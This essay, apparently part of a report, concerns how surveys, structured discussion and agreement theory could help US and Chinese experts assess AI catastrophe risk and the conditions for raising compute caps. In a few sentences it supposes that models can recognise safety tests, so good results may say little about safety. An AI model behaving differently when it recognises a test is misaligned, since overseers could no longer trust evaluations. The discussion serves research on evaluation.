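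For AI, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). The probability of catastrophe is C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance. Lohn applies this to a group of sceptics who put the risk at 0.1% and a worried group who put it at 25%. The sceptics' view could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same evidence for catastrophe, but the sceptics would also have a lot of evidence against it, while the worried group would think that almost nobody knows anything.

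These triplets are hypothetical, since nobody asked the two groups for them. If a survey did ask, the organisers of a later discussion would know where to begin. In Lohn's example, the sceptics should explain their evidence that no catastrophe will happen, and further discussion of the case for catastrophe would be wasted. If both groups had strong but opposite evidence, they would have to compare it piece by piece.

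One weakness of Lohn's method, as he admits, is that experts have had less practice with these questions than with probabilities. Another is that the rules for combining several experts' answers can give very different results. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and both assign their remaining certainty to no catastrophe, one common rule gives a combined Plausibility of about 4% and another gives 32%. A survey could avoid this second problem by publishing the individual answers without combining them.

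### What experts can't do on a questionnaire

A passive survey can show how widely researchers' views vary, including the views of those who never speak at conferences. It can also reveal agreement that nobody had noticed because the loudest people in a debate often hold unusual opinions. Without the baseline a survey provides, no one could tell whether a dialogue had changed anything.

Surveys are worse at finding out why people hold their views. The Forecasting Research Institute partly gets around this by asking its experts to explain their reasons in writing, and they wrote more than 460,000 words over the first three rounds. In 2026, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protective rules before a very large one happened. This looks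 like a crux, but in a survey, an expert who expects such warnings to work doesn't have to reply to one who thinks they will come too late.

Interviews have the same limitation, even though an interviewer can ask follow-up questions. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed on timelines and on how to govern it, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Researchers who disagreed did not hear each other's arguments in the interviews.

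People who answer a questionnaire separately also can't agree on what its words mean. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, but the researchers deliberately left the term undefined, so two people who ticked the same box may have had very different machines in mind. Definitions help only up to a point. Grace and colleagues carefully defined both milestones in their survey and still got answers 69 years apart. In conversation, one expert can ask another whether a system that needs human help once a week would count.

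Field also tried something close to filling the gaps in knowledge that it found, by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. One was Stuart Russell's summary of the fears about alignment, and another was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and the data were too weak to show that any text had an effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the organisers of a dialogue should not expect much from handing out reading material, because an expert who finds a text unconvincing needs somebody to answer her objection.

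Finally, an anonymous answer doesn't commit an expert to anything. She may say in a survey that a certain test would be enough, then ask for a second test when a model passes the first. If she had said so to colleagues who wrote it down, she would at least have to explain what had changed.

### The American and Chinese survey

Little is known about the views of the Chinese experts whom Finke wants to survey alongside American ones. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, about 8% of the researchers who said where they worked named China. These roughly 300 people all answered in English. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Peking University and Tsinghua University, conducted by two people affiliated with Peking University. According to the Jamestown Foundation, which published the results, 43% of the students opposed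 a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems and 35% supported it. The students' answers don't show whether Chinese AI experts would support a treaty with conditions for ending it.

Finke's two questions, about risks and about promising methods, would produce lists of worries and favourite research fields, but would not show what anyone considers sufficient for AI development to continue safely. A better approach would be to ask everybody about the same decision. For example, respondents could be told that a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 operations and that governments are considering a cap of 10^25, then asked what would have to be true before they accepted the higher cap. They should answer in their own words first, because a ready-made list would steer them.

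Then they could go through a list of candidate conditions, such as a test of resistance to misuse or a safety case that independent assessors have approved, and mark those they would insist on. The most important question would come next, which is whether they would accept the higher cap if all the conditions they marked were met. Anyone who answers "no" has given only necessary conditions and should say what is missing. The answers would also show how much the experts' lists overlap, and therefore how many conditions a package would need to satisfy all of them.

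Respondents should also guess how experts in the other country will answer. If 70% of Chinese experts would insist on independent testing and American experts guess 30%, publishing the result could correct a false belief that the two groups disagree. Finke hopes for this kind of unexpected common ground, and a survey could reveal it without any dialogue. The survey could also include Lohn's two questions about evidence, asked once about rogue AI and once about misuse.

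Translation needs care because the usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. A Chinese expert who wants AI to be *anquan* could be thinking of hackers, while an American who wants it to be safe could be thinking of rogue AI. The organisers should have a second translator put the Chinese questions back into English and compare the result with the original. They should also guarantee anonymity, since experts in either country may hesitate to contradict their government or employer. With 200 randomly chosen experts from each country, a difference between the countries of less than about ten percentage points could easily be due to chance, even if everyone answered honestly.

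Some survey results would help a later dialogue much more than others. If most experts on both sides insist on the same condition, participants can skip whether it is needed and discuss how to test it. If experts split over a condition and those who reject it mostly don't know the research behind it, the organisers should start by explaining that research. If the split remains among experts who know the research well, it is a good candidate for a long discussion. The average probability of doom in each country would give participants almost nothing to work on.

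### Repeating the survey

Organisers could test Finke's expectation that beliefs about AI risk will converge by asking the same people the same questions every six months or so, without arranging any discussion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar case for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, because following individuals may help separate real changes of mind from noise. If each round had a new sample, a change in the results might only mean that different people had answered.

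The panel has twice rated the impact AI will have by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. On the scale it used, 8 means a technology of the century, like electricity, and 10 means something comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average of the superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, rose from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap between the two groups shrank by about half in nine months, without any organised discussion.

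This modestly supports Finke's expectation. The question was about AI's impact, not its dangers, and the averages of two groups can move closer while the people within each group remain as divided as before. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a point. Some of those who moved may have changed their minds, and others may have answered a hard question differently on another day. Repeating a few questions after two or three weeks, before much news has come out, would show how much of the movement is noise.

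Organisers should also measure agreement directly instead of relying on the average. If a share p of experts would insist on a condition, the chance that two randomly chosen experts agree about it is p² + (1 − p)². When support rises from 30% to 50%, agreement falls from 58% to 50%. When support rises from 50% to 90%, agreement climbs to 82%. If sceptics drop out of the panel, agreement among the remaining members will rise even though nobody has changed their mind.

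Once two or three survey rounds have shown how fast views converge without dialogue, the organisers could invite a random half of the panel to a structured dialogue while the other half only keeps answering the questions. If agreement rose by fifteen points among those invited and by five among the rest, the dialogue would have added about ten. The main difficulty is that many AI researchers know each other. Participants would tell colleagues in the other half about the discussions, which would make the dialogue look less effective than it was.

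## Why would talking bring experts closer together, and closer to the truth?

Experts often disagree because they have seen different evidence. One may have spent years attacking the safeguards of language models while another has read a company's internal test results, and neither has time to pass on everything she knows. But they can share their conclusions, which carry information about the evidence behind them. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

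### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that under certain assumptions two people cannot knowingly hold different probabilities for the same event. The two must start with a common prior, meaning that before seeing any evidence they give the same probability to every possible state of the world. Each then sees some private evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, to get a posterior. Their posteriors must also be common knowledge, which means each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The posteriors must then be equal, even if neither person knows what evidence the other has seen.

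The proof starts with the smallest set of states that both people commonly know to contain the true one. This set splits exactly into groups, and the first person can't distinguish the states within a group. Because her posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group, so it equals the probability of the event given the whole set. The same reasoning applies to the second person and the same set, so his posterior must equal hers.

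Many people find this hard to accept. When Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis first read the paper as students in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe it, they recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023).

### Reaching agreement one estimate at a time

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed how two people can come to have common knowledge of their posteriors, which Aumann had not explained. They take turns stating their probabilities, each revising their own after hearing the other's. If each has only finitely many possible pieces of evidence, they reach the same probability after finitely many turns.

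In an example of the kind they studied, someone draws one of nine tickets, numbered 1 to 9, and asks A and B how likely it is that the number is 3 or 4. A is told only which of the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the number. B is told only which of the groups {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it. Each knows what the other's three groups are. The ticket is number 1, so A knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, and B knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4.

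| Statement | Tickets it publicly rules out | Tickets left |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, because A would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| B: 1/2 | 5 and 6, because B would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| A: 1/3 | 4, because A would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| B: 1/3 | None | 1 to 3 |

A's second answer repeats her first, but it changes B's mind. If the ticket had been 4, A would have known only that it was 4, 5 or 6, and she would also have started at 1/3. She would then have inferred from B's answer of 1/2 that the ticket was 4, and moved to 1. She stayed at 1/3, so B can rule out ticket 4 and also moves to 1/3.

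A one-off survey would have recorded 1/3 and 1/2. The average of those answers, 5/12, is not what either expert would believe with both clues. If the organisers published the answers and repeated the survey, the second round would produce 1/3 and 1/2 again, because B can rule out ticket 4 only after seeing A's second answer. The experts would agree in the third round, but organisers who stopped after two would think they were stuck. So a survey can also bring experts together if they see one another's answers and can answer again. Finke's contrast between dialogue and a passive assessment holds for surveys without that feedback.

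In this example B also moves closer to the truth, since the ticket is neither 3 nor 4. If it had been 3, A and B would have had exactly the same conversation, but B would have moved away from the truth. His estimate still becomes more accurate on average, with its mean squared error over the three tickets that remain possible falling from 1/4 to 2/9.

Other conversations take much longer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two people can repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of rounds before agreeing. In their later paper, they showed that any finite series of estimates could be the start of a rational conversation, provided that when someone claims to be certain, the other person agrees at once. Two people could agree on 1/4 for several rounds and then both jump to 3/4. A long deadlock at a conference therefore does not prove that the speakers are irrational, and an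 early agreement may not last.

*The Complexity of Agreement*, by Scott Aaronson, shows that such conversations need not be long. Aaronson had suspected that they would usually take absurdly long, which might have explained why real people keep disagreeing. But on the order of 1/(δε²) short messages are enough to bring two people's estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however much each person knows. Tightening the tolerance ε from ten percentage points to a tenth of a point multiplies this bound by 10,000, and experts on AI risk may need that precision. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives the example of two people who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and at 1 in 10 billion. Their estimates are less than one percentage point apart, but nobody would say that they agree.

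Reaching agreement can take a lot of computation even when it takes few messages. In Aaronson's version for people with limited computing power, the calculation time grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he admits that the procedure is impractical. A reviewer of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong writes that humans who try the procedure hear that a colleague's probability is now 70% and have no idea what she must have seen to arrive at it. The reviewer concludes that people need to share their observations and analysis as well as their numbers. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect more from a conversation than from published survey answers.

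### What common knowledge adds

In the ticket example, A and B knew each other's first answers before either of them spoke. A knew that the ticket was 1, 2 or 3, so B's answer had to be 1/2. B knew that A's answer had to be 1/3, because it would be 1/3 for any of the four tickets B thought possible. Saying the numbers aloud still helped, because B did not know whether A knew B's answer. If the ticket had been 4, A would have been unsure whether B's answer was 1/2 or 0.

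The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) defines mutual knowledge as what everybody in a group knows, even if nobody knows that the others know it. Two people with mutual knowledge of their posteriors can keep disagreeing, as A and B did at first. A public statement turns mutual knowledge into common knowledge.

The difference also matters when experts already agree in private. Suppose thirty experts would each accept independent testing as a condition for raising a compute cap, but each believes the other twenty-nine would reject it. A published survey could correct that belief. If all thirty say in the same room that they would accept the condition, each also knows that everyone else has heard it. An expert who was afraid of looking naive, or a company that would accept the condition only if its rivals did, then has less reason to hold back.

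Approximate common knowledge is enough to bring people's beliefs close together. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that if each person comes to know the other's estimate approximately over time, their final estimates are approximately equal. Acting together can require more. In a well-known game theory example, two players want to take a risky step together and confirm it by email, but any message may get lost. However many confirmations arrive, the sender of the last one can't be sure it got through, so rational players may still not dare to act. Two governments that want to relax a treaty at the same moment would do better to sign something in public than to exchange private assurances.

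### Agreement by averaging

People can also converge without learning anything. In *Reaching a Consensus*, the statistician Morris DeGroot (1974) modelled a group in which each member repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's, including their own.

Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 41%, and in each round of discussion both revise their estimates by giving a weight of 0.9 to their own and 0.1 to the other's. After one round they are at 5% and 37%. The gap shrinks by a fifth each round, from 40 percentage points to 32 after the first and about 4 after the tenth, as both estimates approach 21%. The calculation doesn't use the true risk, so the estimates would approach 21% whether the true risk were 1% or 80%.

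The final figure depends on who listens to whom. If the second expert gives the first a weight of 0.3 while the first gives him 0.1, they end up at 11%, and the first expert has three times as much influence on the result. In a large group, a person gains influence when influential people listen to her, and *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) notes that one such listener can be enough. If no single person keeps much influence as the group grows, individual errors cancel out and the consensus approaches the truth, at least when the initial opinions are right on average. A famous researcher whom everyone quotes can prevent this. New evidence can help. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (2019) describes a model in which a constant supply of new evidence, together with basic connections between people, overcomes any individual's influence.

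Final estimates can sometimes show whether people learned from each other or just averaged, because only learning can take them outside the range of their starting estimates. The LessWrong reviewer imagines a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice, and Abigail and Benjamin each see one randomly chosen flip, possibly the same one. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When Abigail says so, Benjamin goes up to about 94%, because she may have seen the other flip. Averaging would have left them both at 90%. If every participant in a dialogue on AI risk finishes between the most worried and the least worried starting estimates, they may have learned something or just averaged.

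### What keeps experts apart

Real experts don't talk like A and B. Somebody who has heard only A's first answer of 1/3 would expect B to say 1/2 with a probability of 2/3 and 0 otherwise, which averages to A's 1/3. In general, the audience of such a conversation can't expect the second speaker's estimate to be higher or lower, on average, than the first's. (Aaronson claims that the first speaker can't predict this either, but that is too strong, because A knows that B will say 1/2.) But at a debate about AI risk, the audience can usually predict that the famous sceptic will give the lower number, and the same prediction will probably be right next year.

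One reason experts may disagree is that they have different priors. Suppose one expert starts with a 0.1% probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and another starts with 25%. Both then see the same evidence, which is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Using Bayes' rule, the first expert updates to about 1% and the second to about 77%. Both have reasoned correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 25 to 76 percentage points. Talking about this evidence won't bring them together, since they already agree on what it is and how strong it is.

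Philosophers and economists dispute whether such a difference in priors can be reasonable. Aaronson, following Cowen and Hanson, suggests asking what caused it. If the cause is a person's teachers or career, these count as evidence too, and the two people had the same prior at some earlier time. If the cause is genes, it is odd to trust an opinion that you would not hold if your genes were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the opposing view that insisting only different information can justify different probabilities restates the assumption of a common prior without defending it. Whichever view is right, two researchers can't trace everything that shaped their views on AI in one conversation. They could more usefully look for the general assumption that each started from, such as that new technologies usually turn out fine or that more intelligent species tend to displace others,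 and discuss how well it fits AI.

Distrust blocks convergence even with a common prior. When A repeats 1/3, B can rule out ticket 4 only if he is sure that she would have said 1 for ticket 4. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that she would have stuck to 1/3 anyway, out of pride or because her employer prefers that answer, he can only halve the weight he gives ticket 4, and he ends up at 3/7, or about 43%. If he thinks she would have said 1/3 whatever the ticket was, he learns nothing from the repetition and stays at 1/2. An AI company's employee who says at a meeting that her company's model is safe has the same problem even if she is honest, because her listeners can't be sure she would admit it if the model were unsafe.

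Experts may also listen only to people who already think much as they do. *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) studies a model in which people average only the opinions within a certain distance of their own. The group may then reach a consensus, split into two camps or break into many. For example, if six experts start at 5%, 10%, 15%, 50%, 55% and 60% and ignore anyone more than fifteen points away, then after one round three of them are at 10% and three at 55%, and they stay there. Each camp agrees perfectly, so anyone who surveyed only one camp would find a consensus.

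Milder forms of isolation slow a group down. Aaronson's bound for a group of N people is on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages, where d is the largest number of steps a message needs to get from one person to another. For thirty experts, d is 1 if they all talk to each other directly, but 29 if they form a chain in which each talks only to the next, which makes the bound 841 times as high. The bound is only an upper limit, but it suggests that American and Chinese experts should meet directly instead of relying on a few well-connected colleagues to carry messages.

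Finally, Aumann's theorem covers only probabilities. Experts who agree on every probability can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and more evidence about the risk won't settle that disagreement.

### When agreement is evidence

If two experts give different answers to the same factual question, at least one of them is wrong, but they may both be wrong even if they agree. In an example adapted from Frongillo and colleagues, Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and estimate the chance that the two coins match. Both say 1/2, and they will keep saying 1/2 however often they share their estimates, although either would know the answer if the other revealed their coin. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) uses the term "false consensus" for agreement on a number that does not reflect what people know between them.

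Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. The LessWrong reviewer shows why with two slightly unfair dice, whose six faces each have a different probability, from 16.4% to 17.0%. Someone who rolls one die and states the exact probability that the other will match it reveals what she rolled. This works only if people report exact numbers, because experts who round to the nearest whole percent would say 16% or 17%, and most of the information would be lost.

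In the coin example, agreement doesn't imply accuracy because neither result is useful without the other. Frongillo and colleagues proved that agreement does imply accuracy when the two people's information consists of substitutes, meaning roughly that each piece is less useful to someone who already has the other. "Accurate" here means close to the estimate they would reach if they shared everything. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) includes a related theorem that if people's private evidence is independent given the true state, and they come to agree on their beliefs, they have exchanged all the relevant information.

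Evidence about AI may often be more like the coins. Suppose one researcher knows that a model behaves well in a certain test, and another knows that models of this type can recognise that test. Together, these facts imply that the good result may be very weak evidence that the model is safe. The researchers may never make this connection if they only compare their overall estimates of the model's safety. They are more likely to make it if they discuss the test itself.

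The number of experts who agree can also be misleading. Suppose that n experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation r. Their average is then as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. With thirty experts and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 30/9.7, or about 3. Inviting more people hardly helps, because this number can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would make the same thirty experts equivalent to almost 8 independent ones.

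Experts' errors are correlated when they have read the same papers, trained in the same laboratories or relied on the same tests. Similarly, Abigail and Benjamin may have seen the same flip of the coin, in which case they should stay 90% sure that it favours heads. If they saw different flips, they should be almost 99% sure. They could find out which by asking each other one question. Thirty AI experts could likewise ask how many of them would change their minds if a particular experiment turned out to be flawed.

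*How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, discusses a prediction contest in which only 6 of 2,231 players did better than the crowd. The post also reports that most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few people added, and that averaging with friends may help less than averaging with strangers. This suggests that a panel on AI risk should have a modest number of people from very different backgrounds.

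Discussion makes experts' errors more correlated. If thirty people talk until they all hold the same view, they also share any error in it, so their thirty signatures count as one opinion. That opinion may be much better than any of the thirty they started with if they pooled their evidence well, or worse than their original average if they followed the most confident speaker. Organisers should therefore record everyone's judgement privately before the discussion starts, so that they can report how many experts reached the conclusion on their own as well as what the group concluded together.

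### Miller and Solomon on scientific consensus

Most outsiders can't measure correlations between experts' errors, but they can look at how a consensus came about. In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller gives three conditions under which shared knowledge is the best explanation for an agreement, rather than, say, shared interests or luck. The experts should mean the same things by their terms and share basic background assumptions, which he calls social calibration. Their agreement should appear to rest on varied evidence from different methods. And it should include people with different social positions and interests, such as men and women, or researchers in industry and in universities.

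Each of these would be a problem for a consensus today on sufficient conditions for continuing AI development. Researchers use "AGI" and "safe" in different senses, so they may sometimes agree only in words. Much of the evidence about whether a model is safe comes from tests that share a weakness, since a model that recognises one test as a test may recognise others. As for diversity, agreement between a company's chief scientist, an academic sceptic and a Chinese regulator would be much stronger evidence than agreement among people who all work for AI companies, or who all belong to groups that campaign for a pause.

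One objection to Miller is that his conditions are hard to meet together. People who share background assumptions are likely to make the same mistakes, while people from very different backgrounds may not mean the same thing by "safe". But experts can agree on definitions without agreeing on how the world works, and a dialogue could spend its first day settling those definitions. A consensus that fails his conditions may still be right, but outsiders have less reason to rely on it until they have looked at the evidence for themselves.

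The philosopher Miriam Solomon is more sceptical about reaching consensus through meetings. In *The Social Epistemology of NIH Consensus Conferences* (2007), she examined a programme that the US National Institutes of Health started in 1977 to settle disputed medical questions. At each conference, a panel with no stake in the dispute heard experts for a couple of days and then wrote a joint statement under great time pressure. Solomon found that the conferences often took place after researchers had already agreed, so the panels could do little to resolve the controversy, and their statements mainly told doctors and the public what specialists already thought. In other work she argues that group deliberation encourages groupthink, in which members suppress their doubts to avoid conflict. She thinks that combining independent opinions is often better, and that dissent is useful because it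 keeps scientists working on several approaches at once.

Publicising an existing agreement is more valuable than this criticism suggests. It can turn scattered private agreement into common knowledge, which governments may need before they act. Solomon's preference for dissent also suits research better than treaties. Laboratories can pursue rival theories for decades, but someone has to decide whether to raise a compute cap this year, using whatever the experts can offer. Groupthink is a more serious worry, but organisers can reduce it by collecting private judgements before the discussion and publishing the objections of those who still disagree afterwards.

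Her point about timing is harder to answer. Experts who meet before there is much evidence may agree for bad reasons, but if they wait until the evidence is overwhelming, they have little left to discuss. A meeting can be most useful between these points, when the evidence exists but different people hold different parts of it. Competing companies hold much of the evidence about AI, so the success of a dialogue may depend on what their employees are allowed to tell each other.

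## Which ways of running a discussion improve expert judgement?

An ordinary expert meeting has few rules. People bring their opinions and whatever evidence they are allowed to share, talk for a few hours, and end with a joint statement or a vote. They can question each other and correct mistakes on the spot. But the most senior or talkative person may dominate, and someone who disagrees may keep quiet.

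Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, designed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts exchange knowledge without the social pressure. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) explains that the experts never meet. Each fills in a questionnaire anonymously, and a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the group's answers, usually the average or median. In the classic version, anyone whose answer falls in the highest or lowest quarter may have to give reasons. The experts then answer again, and this repeats until the answers stop changing much. The result is the average or median of the final answers.

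Delphi's main weakness is that nobody can ask a follow-up question. To save work, many organisers also leave out the experts' reasons. The process then becomes a repeated survey in which experts see only one another's numbers, so someone who learns that her estimate is unusually high doesn't know why the others are lower.

In estimate-talk-estimate, also known as the nominal group technique, experts write down private estimates, discuss them aloud, and then write new private estimates, which the organisers average. The discussion lets people explain their reasoning, but it also lets the most eloquent speakers have too much influence.

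The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi with a discussion in the middle:

1. Each expert studies the question alone and gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Asking in these steps reduces overconfidence.
2. The experts see everyone's estimates, usually under code names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the differences, either live or by email.
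3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

Experts using IDEA don't have to agree, or even change their first estimates. They use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording, test the reasoning and share evidence. IDEA therefore produces individual estimates and a pooled one, but no joint recommendation, so a negotiator who needs a yes or a no must get it some other way.

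### How well Delphi works

Rowe and Wright counted the studies that compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in one. They were more accurate than the average of separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. The second comparison is more relevant to Finke's claim about passive surveys.

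However, a count of wins does not measure the size of the improvement. Many of the participants were students answering questions such as what the diameter of Jupiter is, and experts may react differently to feedback. In one experiment that Rowe and Wright cite, staff of a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field, and less accurate on other questions.

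Some of the improvement may also come from having a second try. In studies where a control group answered repeatedly without feedback, the feedback in the Delphi groups was useless or even harmful. It usually consisted of averages alone. To test whether that was the problem, Rowe and Wright showed some people the others' reasons, some only averages and some nothing. Those who saw reasons improved the most, although they changed their forecasts less than the others. Their changes tended to move them towards the right answer, unlike the larger changes in the other two groups. Counting how many experts change their minds is therefore a poor way to judge a dialogue.

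It is less clear that experts need to hear the reasons aloud. Of six studies that compared Delphi with estimate-talk-estimate, two favoured talking, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), an earlier review, also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. This helps anyone who wants to bring American and Chinese experts together, because a written exchange is cheaper and easier to keep anonymous, and it gives translators time to work.

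More rounds don't always improve accuracy. Opinions generally keep converging, but in one study accuracy peaked in the third round and then fell, and in another it stopped improving after the fourth. Rowe and Wright think adding rounds to force a consensus would be a mistake if experts have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts.

### Agreement without accuracy, and accuracy without much agreement

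In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland and the number of murders there in 2006. The students sat in groups of twelve, answered each question five times, and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two questions, every individual answer for another two, and nothing about the others' answers for the remaining two. They could not talk or give reasons.

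When students saw other people's answers, their own moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also tended to end up near the edge of the group's range, so an outsider would have been wrong to look for it in the middle.

Individual students can become more accurate in such an experiment while the group's average does not. Suppose two people guess 80 and 140 when the right answer is 100. Their average is 110, which is off by 10. If both then move to 110, each is closer to the truth, but the average is still 110. In general, the squared error of a group's average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. If the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the members' average squared error must have fallen. An organiser could truthfully report that the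 participants in a dialogue became more accurate, even though the combined estimate that governments would use was no better.

The method of combining answers can matter more than any discussion. The students' first estimates of Swiss population density averaged 2,644 people per square kilometre because of a few enormous guesses, while the median was 130 and the true figure was 184. Researchers' estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are skewed in the same way, so organisers should choose how to combine answers before they see them.

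People answer questions better when they can discuss them. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 5,180 people at a public event. Everyone first answered eight questions privately, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

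The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Answering a second time can't explain the result, because the crowd's error fell by less than 3% on questions the groups had not discussed. In a smaller follow-up experiment, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together. They rated this description 7.7 out of 10 on average, and rated "we averaged our estimates" between 3.5 and 5.0, depending on the question.

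A single group's answer, however, was no more accurate than the average of five separate answers. The advantage appeared only when the researchers combined three or more groups. Opinions moved closer together within groups, but the groups' averages moved further apart, so someone who watched only one group would have seen a consensus forming and missed that other groups were settling on different answers. Navajas and colleagues made use of these differences by combining the revised answers of five people from five different groups. The average of those five answers was more accurate than the average of all the first answers in the auditorium.

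This suggests that the organisers of a dialogue on AI should divide twenty-five experts into five separate panels instead of one large one. If the panels reach the same conclusion, that is much better evidence than one large panel's agreement. If they don't, the organisers can compare the arguments that led to their different conclusions.

The experiments in Zurich and at the public event used members of the public or students. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested IDEA in a setting closer to the work of an expert panel. In early 2016, 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef estimated 14 quantities that scientists would measure later that year, such as water temperature and the number of starfish on a particular reef. They worked in eight groups over five weeks, by email and a conference call.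 Eighteen people withdrew after the first estimates, and one question could not be checked because the data collectors changed their methods.

Before any discussion, the median individual's error was 0.042 on the researchers' measure. Averaging the first estimates within each group reduced the median group error to 0.032, and after the discussion it was 0.027. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from averaging, which needs no dialogue. The groups' intervals should have contained the right answer 80% of the time. They did so 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% after it.

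The participants hardly converged. They typically changed only three of their thirteen best guesses, and about two thirds of the changes were improvements. Some of the biggest gains came from correcting misunderstandings. One participant had put the density of starfish at 60 per survey tow. After seeing the group's estimates, he realised his mistake and changed his answer to 0.6, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

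The experiment had no control group, so Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that people may have improved just because they answered twice. When a group's average changed, it became more accurate only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Experience and self-rated expertise didn't predict who would be accurate, and the average of all 58 remaining participants was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine. A government that invites only the most famous AI experts may therefore gain less accuracy than it expects.

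All these tests used questions whose answers somebody could look up or measure. Nobody can check a panel's probability of an AI catastrophe this way, so the case for using these methods on AI risk is an argument by analogy. Organisers could strengthen it by also asking questions they can check within a few months, such as whether testers will break a new model's safeguards by a certain date. If discussion makes the experts less accurate on those questions, there is little reason to trust its effect on the ones nobody can check.

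### Panels on AI risk

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tried IDEA with cybersecurity experts in a two-hour online workshop. The experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI model's help. They were told to assume that the group's chance without AI was 25%, and that a given hacking puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. For each of five puzzles, they had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

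The experts worked in two groups, and each group converged on its own answer. For the fourth puzzle, the three remaining members of Group A started at 40%, 55% and 60% and finished at 55%, 60% and 60%. The two in Group B started at 32% and 35% and both finished at 33%. The gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A thought that a model able to solve such puzzles would greatly help unskilled criminals, while Group B thought that success on tidy puzzles was weak evidence about messy real attacks. The samples are tiny, but the pattern is the same as in the large experiment by Navajas and colleagues. If the organisers had run only one group, they would have reported a consensus and missed this disagreement about what the puzzles show.

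The discussion also exposed misunderstandings. One expert's estimate for the first puzzle fell from 75% to 30% after the group discussion. Murray and colleagues left out two other experts' answers because those experts had misread the question. Participants asked how well the target would defend itself and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. The researchers concluded that the scenario needed much more detail.

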